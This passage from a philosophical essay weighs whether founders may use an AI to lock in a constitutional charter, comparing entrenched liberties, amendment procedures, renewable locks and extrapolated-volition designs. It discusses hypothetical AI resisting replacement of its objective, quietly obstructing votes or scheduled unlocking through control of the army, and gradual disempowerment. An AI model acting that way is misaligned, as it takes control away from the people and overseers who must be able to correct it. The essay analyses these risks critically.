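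*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) reports an experiment closer to civic life, in which small groups discussed moral questions, some with an AI teammate. Speakers in groups with a supportive AI scored 0.86 on average for backing up their claims, compared with 0.76 in groups without an AI. Groups with an AI that argued against them scored only 0.77. Mill would have expected a higher score, because he thought that people understand their own opinions best when they have to defend them. The scores come from discussions in which the AI was still taking part, so they show that an AI can improve a debate but not whether the improvement lasts afterwards.

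The founders have some reason to think that an AI can maintain their institutions without ruining people's skills, but it would have to make people do a lot of thinking that it could do faster itself.

### Whole societies

Mill was writing about nations, and experiments on individuals can't show what happens to a nation over eighty years. Kulveit and colleagues try to describe such changes in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over these roles, people may keep their votes but lose their influence, even if nobody seizes power. The paper cites an earlier description by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which competition pushes institutions to hand control to AI because automated institutions work faster.

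The founders' charter holds the AI to its purpose, so the courts shouldn't get worse just because they no longer depend on people. But that answers only part of the argument, which also applies to people's competence. A country that relies on juries has to make sure that ordinary people can follow evidence, whereas the founders' society will do so only if the charter requires it or voters keep paying for it.

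This argument is about what might happen and doesn't rest on measurements of societies where it already has. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their power. That assumption matters less here, because the founders have already built their system. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but those results come from 15 minutes of work on fractions, which is very different from a population losing control of its government.

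The other account concerns a feedback loop in people's beliefs. Language models learn from what people write, people pick up beliefs from the models, and later models learn from what those people write. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suspect that this loop entrenches existing beliefs and could lead a whole population to agree on something false.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that people in the founders' society are 60% confident that the AI reads the difference principle correctly, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. They ask a model trained on their own writings, and it expresses the same confidence. If they mistake this for independent evidence, they will multiply their odds by the model's. When developers train a new model on the result, the same thing happens again, so if $o_t$ is the odds after $t$ rounds,

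$$o_{t+1} = o_t^2$$

The odds rise from 1.5 to 2.25, then to about 5.1, and then to about 25.6. After these three rounds people are 96% confident, although nobody has learned anything about the difference principle.

Qiu and colleagues built a formal model of the process and also looked at real use of GPT models. They found that diversity fell suddenly after new versions came out and then stayed lower. This fits their hypothesis, but diversity may also have fallen because the new versions attracted different users or led people to use them for different things. The researchers predict an eventual convergence on false beliefs but did not measure it.

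The loop is a particular problem for an AI that updates its reading of the charter as public opinion changes, although such an AI would otherwise seem more respectful of the living. If people got their opinions from the AI, it would be updating its reading to match opinions it had shaped. The founders' AI avoids this problem because it ignores public opinion, but people who consult it or similar systems about justice could still become increasingly sure of what they already believed.

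### Would anyone practise judgement that can change nothing?

Even the best AI teacher needs pupils who are willing to make an effort, and Mill thought that only someone with "a very unusual taste for intellectual exercise" would study public affairs without any prospect of affecting them.

This seems too strong. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so if people learned about politics only to affect the result, hardly anyone would bother. Many people don't, but plenty of others follow politics closely for years. In Liu's experiments, participants knew their pay didn't depend on their answers, and people in the control groups still skipped no more than 11% of the final problems. But they were paid to spend about 15 minutes on the task, which is very different from keeping up an interest in constitutional law for a lifetime.

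One of Mill's own examples also counts against him. He observes that the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy had been pupils of the Jesuits, whose schools were not meant to produce rebels. Although these men lived under an absolute monarchy that gave them no share in government, they became some of its sharpest critics. But they had some hope that a king would listen or that the monarchy would fall, and people living under the founders' AI have no such hope.

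Mill considers a despot who resembles the founders' AI. This ruler allows a free press, lets people manage local affairs, and perhaps accepts elected councils, but keeps the final say for himself. Mill concedes that this would remove many of the evils of despotism and that people's capacity for public affairs could grow. But he doesn't think the arrangement can last, because most people will eventually disagree with the ruler, who must then give way or suppress them. Mill is sure that the ruler would lose a long conflict.

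Mill could be sure that the king would lose because a king depends on people who obey him. The founders' AI doesn't, so the conflict need not end in its defeat. The woman and her neighbours could keep objecting all their lives, or they could give up and turn to other interests. Mill's reasoning suggests that most would give up, and that a few enthusiasts would keep studying the charter as some people now study Latin.

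A citizen would still get some practice at judging political questions, because she can vote on whatever the charter leaves open. Arguing about a school budget teaches people to weigh evidence and listen to opponents, and some of that skill may carry over to larger questions. But such debates give her no particular reason to ask whether the charter itself is just, so she would get the least practice at the skill most useful for finding the founders' mistakes.

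None of these experiments varied whether people's judgements would have any effect. A researcher could vary this by recruiting panels of citizens to study a local dispute, then telling half the panels that the council will follow their verdict and the other half that the council will ignore it. If the panels that expected to be ignored learned as much and argued as hard as the others, Mill's claim about motive would look doubtful.

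Even that trial would not reproduce the woman's situation, because members of the ignored panels could still campaign against the council. Any pilot would have this limitation in a society whose people can still change their institutions. Present evidence suggests that people can keep their skills while working alongside an AI if they continue to reason for themselves. No one knows whether they would continue to do so for generations without the power to reform their institutions, and the founders could find out for certain only by locking in the charter.

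## Can part of the bequest be fixed and the rest left open?

The founders' charter fixes everything in it, but the founders could have the AI lock in only a few things and leave the rest to the people who live later. They might entrench only the basic liberties, or only a procedure for making changes. They might let the lock expire unless each generation renews it. Or they might give the AI an objective that follows people's judgement as it improves.

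### Entrench the basic liberties

Under this arrangement, the AI would refuse to certify any law that repealed freedom of speech, freedom of conscience or another basic liberty, or that took one away from some group of citizens. Taxes, savings, the system of government and the AI's other duties would return to ordinary politics, where a majority could change them. Citizens and their courts would decide what the liberties mean. The woman born eighty years later could choose a parliamentary system, or more leisure and less income, but she couldn't bring back censorship. This is roughly the narrow lock that Rawls's limit on amendments would support.

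Tremmel argues against rigid constitutions but makes an exception for human rights that nobody disputes. As Roznai's survey showed, however, entrenched provisions often protect more than rights. Article 177 of Iran's constitution, which Tremmel quotes, makes the government's democratic character unalterable, along with its Islamic character and the official religion.

Even founders with more self-control would have trouble with the wording. Americans adopted the right to bear arms when guns were muzzle-loading muskets. As Tremmel notes, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the right extends, at least on its face, to weapons that did not exist at the founding. A clause protecting "speech" could raise the same problem if a company used ten million automated speakers to drown out everyone else.

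Leaving the meaning to citizens avoids that problem but creates another. A legislature could keep the legal right to free speech and still allow only licensed newspapers to publish. If the AI blocks only outright repeal, it will allow this law. If it also judges whether laws restrict free speech in practice, it is interpreting the liberty again, and nobody can overrule it. The founders can choose how much of each problem to accept, but they can't eliminate both.

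### Entrench only a way of making changes

The founders could instead lock in only a procedure. Suppose two votes held ten years apart can change anything except this rule, even the liberties and the AI's own objective. Voters decide, and the AI counts the votes and submits to whatever retraining they order.

Norway's constitution uses a similar delay. One parliament receives a proposed amendment, and after the next election two thirds of the new parliament must approve it. According to Tremmel, Norwegians have changed their constitution 200 times since 1814, while Americans have changed theirs only 18 times in 230 years, counting the ten amendments in the Bill of Rights as one change. He attributes the lower American number to the amending rule rather than to greater contentment, since members of Congress propose about 90 amendments a year.

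Requiring a second vote after a delay filters out some bad proposals. Suppose a passing panic gives a bad proposal a majority in one vote out of ten. If the second vote, ten years later, is independent of the first, the proposal wins both only 1% of the time. If the mood lasts, so that the second vote goes the same way half the time, it wins both 5% of the time. The delay protects people fairly well against panic, but much less against a settled prejudice.

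A procedure also has to specify who votes. In 1959 two thirds of Swiss voters, all of them men, refused to give women the vote in national elections, and in 1971 two thirds agreed to it. An unjust electorate corrected itself within twelve years, which a locked charter would never have allowed. But Swiss women had to wait until the men changed their minds, and a group the founders left out would likewise have to wait for the existing voters to admit it.

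This arrangement also depends on an AI that lets people replace its objective. A system built to pursue a goal may have a reason to resist, because the goal is less likely to be achieved once it stops pursuing it. Researchers call a system that accepts correction "corrigible", and nobody has shown how to guarantee that a very capable system will be corrigible. An AI that counted the votes, advised the voters and commanded the army could avoid a revision in many ways without openly refusing it.

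A patient majority can take away a minority's rights even if the AI cooperates perfectly. The procedure gives the woman and her hostile neighbours equally extensive power over her institutions.

### Let the lock expire unless people renew it

Some constitutions contain temporary locks. Tremmel mentions Kuwait's, which forbade any proposal to amend it for its first five years, and Qatar's, which has a ten-year ban. Portugal's parliament must wait five years between ordinary revisions unless four fifths of its members agree to act sooner. The founders could similarly lock their whole charter for a generation, then let the lock expire unless the people then living vote to renew it.

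The best-developed model for such a vote is Tremmel's proposal for constitutional reform commissions. About every 25 years, a commission would sit for up to a year, collect complaints from experts and citizens, and propose changes to individual clauses. Each country would decide whether to elect the members, draw them by lot or appoint experts. The proposals would then go through the country's usual amendment procedure.

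His interval is the time it takes for new voters to become as numerous as the surviving original voters. For example, suppose a country has 100 voters, and each year two of them die and two young people reach voting age. After 25 years, 50 of the original voters remain, and 50 new ones have joined them.

Tremmel, however, rejects constitutions that lapse on a fixed date. Under his scheme, every clause stands unless people change it. This difference matters because the default can decide the outcome. Suppose that a decision needs the support of more than half of all eligible voters, and that 48% want to keep the founders' lock, 42% want to end it and 10% stay at home. Neither side has enough votes, so the lock ends if it expires by default and stays if it continues by default.

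The usual amending procedure can also block a commission's proposals. Tremmel imagines a constitution that can be amended only with 75% support, and a clause that between 67% and 74% of citizens have opposed for a hundred years. He uses the example to show that a clause can survive without people's tacit consent. A commission's proposal to repeal the clause would fail for the same reason. The founders' charter has no amending procedure, so a commission under it could only write reports unless the founders added a binding vote.

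They should also let the lock expire but keep the charter in force. The courts would keep sitting and the taxes would keep coming in, but a vote could then change them. This would avoid the gap between governments that Madison feared.

Renewal makes the lock much easier to justify, because voters who renew it are mostly binding themselves, like the woman who hands over her car keys before a party. The exception is people who come of age between votes. Someone who turns eighteen a year after one renewal can't vote on the lock until she is forty-two. Tremmel replies that ordinary elections treat young people the same way on a smaller scale.

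Regular votes might also help with Mill's worry that nobody studies institutions they can't affect. People need the power to change a charter that harms them, but they can't use it to fix a fault nobody has noticed. A commission spends a year looking for faults, and the coming vote gives everybody else a reason to pay attention. Renewal could still become a formality, especially if the AI's schools taught every generation that it had always gone well.

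The arrangement is most likely to fail when the lock is supposed to open. Fourteen American states ask their voters at regular intervals whether to call a constitutional convention. Tremmel cites a 1970 count of 72 such votes. Voters said yes in 29, but only 21 conventions met, because sitting governments or legislatures obstructed the other eight. The founders should therefore worry that an AI in charge of the army for 25 years could obstruct the opening too.

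### Follow people's judgement as it improves

All these arrangements rely on votes by real people, who may be ignorant or cruel. The founders might prefer an AI that acts on what people would want if they understood more. The best-known version of this idea is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't give him what he wants.

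Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what all of humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes were as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

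Under the proposal, the AI should leave options open and wait where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made. It should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, an early version of the system should call a programmer or shut itself down.

The objective also doesn't have to be permanent. The process can rewrite or replace itself if improved people would want that. Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing list message that extrapolated humankind might choose to write a program other than a friendly AI. A later restatement, *What I Think, If Not Why*, adds that the builders do not directly impress their own values on the system. So the builders would fix only the starting method, and everything else, including the AI itself, would be open to change.

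But only imaginary people have the power to change it. Suppose the woman reads every argument for the AI's tax policy and still rejects it. The AI can reply that a wiser version of her would accept the policy, and she has no way to check. Yudkowsky saw this danger when humans make such claims. He wrote that if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's deeper wishes. He thought different precautions apply to an AI, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He may be right, but even an AI that extrapolated perfectly would leave the woman without a vote.

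The method also contains more of the founders' values than it seems to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) discusses attempts to correct people's preferences by asking what they would want with full information or without addictions. It points out that somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which influences to remove, and that the preferences themselves can't settle this. A founder who thinks religious upbringing distorts judgement will reach a different view of what the public would want from one who thinks it deepens judgement.

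Twenty years after Yudkowsky's essay, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (*ProgressGym*, 2024) tried to learn about moral change from historical records. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and used it to train two language models for each century, as stand-ins for the people of the time. They scored each model on 19 dimensions of morality and outlook, then set an AI three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting later values from earlier ones, and interacting with the stand-ins while its answers influenced them.

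They tested methods that retrained the AI on each century's values and methods that projected the trend forward. Neither was consistently best. The simplest projection always did worse than at least one of the alternatives, which they took as a warning that moral change is more complicated than it looks. They call these results exploratory. Nearly all the text was in English, and the stand-ins could reflect real changes in values only to a limited extent.

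A more basic problem is that the prediction task rewards an AI for matching what people came to believe, whether or not they were right. Qiu and colleagues deliberately did not assume which direction counts as progress. An AI that predicted a country's slide into racial hatred would score well, and if it acted on its forecast, it would speed up the slide.

Edelman and colleagues want models of value that record people's reasons, so that an AI could distinguish someone who has reconsidered what matters to her from someone whose values drifted under pressure or manipulation. They describe this as "still mostly theoretical". LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that any design would be enough. He argues that an AI can follow its stated goal perfectly and still serve one group at another's expense, so institutions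 have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and the people it affects need ways to contest those decisions. If LaCroix is right, an AI that tracks people's judgement would also need something like Tremmel's commissions.

### Keeping the world open

MacAskill's proposal in *What We Owe the Future* is broader than any of these. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes him comparing present society to molten glass that might soon cool and set. Before that happens, he wants people to build a "morally exploratory" world, one that keeps its options open so that moral views can go on improving. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, such a world would have free speech, so that better ideas can spread; fairly free migration, so that people can leave bad societies for better ones; and a variety of political experiments,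 possibly including new cities with their own laws.

If values are going to be locked in anyway, MacAskill would prefer open-minded and exploratory ones. He thinks it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in entirely, in a way everyone can see. Nobody would then need to rush to lock in their own values before a rival did, so developers would have less reason to skimp on safety.

But a world can stay open only if somebody stops people from closing it. To keep it open permanently, somebody would always have to stop any government that wanted to censor its critics, shut its borders and build a machine like the founders'. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values.

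In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill and his movement are acting as legislators for humanity without authorisation. He also thinks that a world committed to exploring morality isn't neutral, because real pluralism has to tolerate people who are closed-minded or distrust moral experiments. For example, a community that believes its laws came from God may not want to live in a world designed to improve on them.

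### Does it wrong people to stop them giving up reform?

The paradox matters to the founders because each of their smaller locks also fixes something. One such lock is the rule that two votes can change anything but the rule itself. Suppose 90% of the woman's grandchildren vote to abolish it and make the charter permanent, and the AI refuses to certify the result. They could complain that a dead generation has overruled them, as one overruled her under the original charter.

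People who want to make the charter permanent have a much weaker complaint than someone born later who would be bound by it. They can live under the charter all their lives and vote down every proposal to change it. They could also copy Portugal and ban new proposals for a few years, provided that the ban expires. The rule only stops them from making the charter permanent for people born after them, so it limits their control over other people's lives but not over their own. The duty of just savings limits each generation in the same way, by forbidding it to use up what it owes the next.

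The rule also does better on Rawls's later test than the founders' original rule did. Someone who might have been an Athenian slave could want Athens to have kept its institutions open to change. That openness would have given her descendants a chance of freedom, though it wouldn't have freed her by itself, since only citizens voted.

The rule still burdens people who think their laws should be beyond question, because their neighbours will always be entitled to question them. This burden is real, though a society that satisfied them would impose a larger one on everybody who disagreed. The rule also does nothing for a minority that expects to be outvoted. If the grandchildren want permanence because they can see that their own children are about to bring back slavery, leaving the laws open to reform will harm the future slaves. That is a reason to entrench the basic liberties as well, and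 so to accept locking in more.

The third difficulty is that people can give up the power to reform without saying so. Suppose a two-thirds majority raises the threshold for later changes from two thirds to 95%. If 90% of voters regret this a generation later, they can't reverse it. The founders could guard against this with a rule that any change making later changes harder expires after 25 years unless voters renew it. They could also apply the rule to itself, so that it needs no further rule to protect it.

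The regress then stops at a fairly small fixed part. An AI that only counts votes, checks dates and refuses permanent changes has an objective narrow enough to audit, and it preserves few of the founders' faults. Citizens can recount the votes themselves. But if nobody can correct the AI, a counting error could be as permanent as an error in the charter, so the founders should ask whether this job needs an AI at all.

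### What developers have published

Two of the best-known documents that companies have published on how their AI systems should behave do not claim to be permanent. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude says that the company expects to revise it. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development, and it forbids Claude to help any group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. It also describes giving AI systems irrevocable high-stakes power, which the founders did when they switched on their machine, as a much further step that Anthropic wants to avoid taking now if possible.

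The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec state that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. They tell models not to evade shutdown or gather resources as goals of their own. They also prohibit using models to erode participation in civic life, which addresses concentrated power less directly than Anthropic's prohibition. OpenAI, too, revises its document from time to time.

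These documents are closer to an entrenched procedure than to the founders' charter, but the company runs the procedure. If the woman lived under an AI of this kind, somebody could change its objective, but she might have no say. Edelman and colleagues add that objectives written in ordinary prose tend to need constant patching, because vague principles fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. This is a further reason to let people revise such texts.

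### How the arrangements compare

The table rates each arrangement on the three things that matter under the two views of the debt. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that the AI does what its builders intended.

| Arrangement | Secure institutions | Civic competence | Power of reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders' charter | Strong | Doubtful | None |
| Entrenched liberties | Fair | Fair | Strong |
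| Entrenched procedure | Weak | Fair | Strong |
| Renewable lock | Fair | Strong | Fair |
| Improved judgement | Unknown | Weak | Weak |

Entrenching the liberties gives fairly good security because it prevents the worst losses, though a legislature can still weaken a liberty without repealing it. Citizens get regular practice at judging most of their institutions, but less at thinking about the liberties the AI protects. They can reform nearly everything, and most of the changes they can't make are ones Rawls thought they had no right to make. But if the founders wrongly included a liberty, nobody can remove it.

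An entrenched procedure gives liberties weak security because a lasting majority can vote any of them away. People have a reason to maintain their civic competence, since their votes count, but nothing in the arrangement requires them to study. Of the four arrangements, this one gives them the most power to reform, as long as the AI actually accepts a new objective.

The renewable lock protects institutions well for 25 years and then exposes them to a vote, so its protection is moderate overall. It helps civic competence most, because each generation has to examine the charter and decide on it. Reform is possible but slow, and someone who discovers an injustice just after a renewal may have to live with it for most of her career.

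An AI that followed the judgements people would make if they were wiser might keep institutions just for longer than any of the alternatives, or it might fail completely. Nobody has built one to test this. People would have little reason to practise judging their institutions if the AI could always consult wiser versions of them. Their actual votes would change nothing unless the AI concluded that their wiser selves wanted votes to count.

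A defender of the fulfilment view could accept the entrenched liberties and might accept a renewable lock if voters were likely to renew it. She would probably prefer an AI that followed improved judgement, if it could be made to work, because it would correct the founders' mistakes and still keep institutions secure. She would reject the entrenched procedure because it leaves later people almost as exposed to a bad majority as they would be without it.

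A defender of the reform view could accept the procedure. She could also accept the renewable lock if its votes were frequent enough, and the entrenched liberties if citizens decided what those liberties meant. She would reject the AI that followed improved judgement, however wise it was, unless it began by handing its power back.

Supporters of the reform view and the fulfilment view could therefore both accept entrenched liberties or a renewable lock. The founders could combine the two by having the AI block the repeal of basic liberties for 25 years at a time. But if a generation declined to renew that protection, supporters of the reform view would let it lapse, while supporters of the fulfilment view would want the AI to keep it for the sake of people not yet born.
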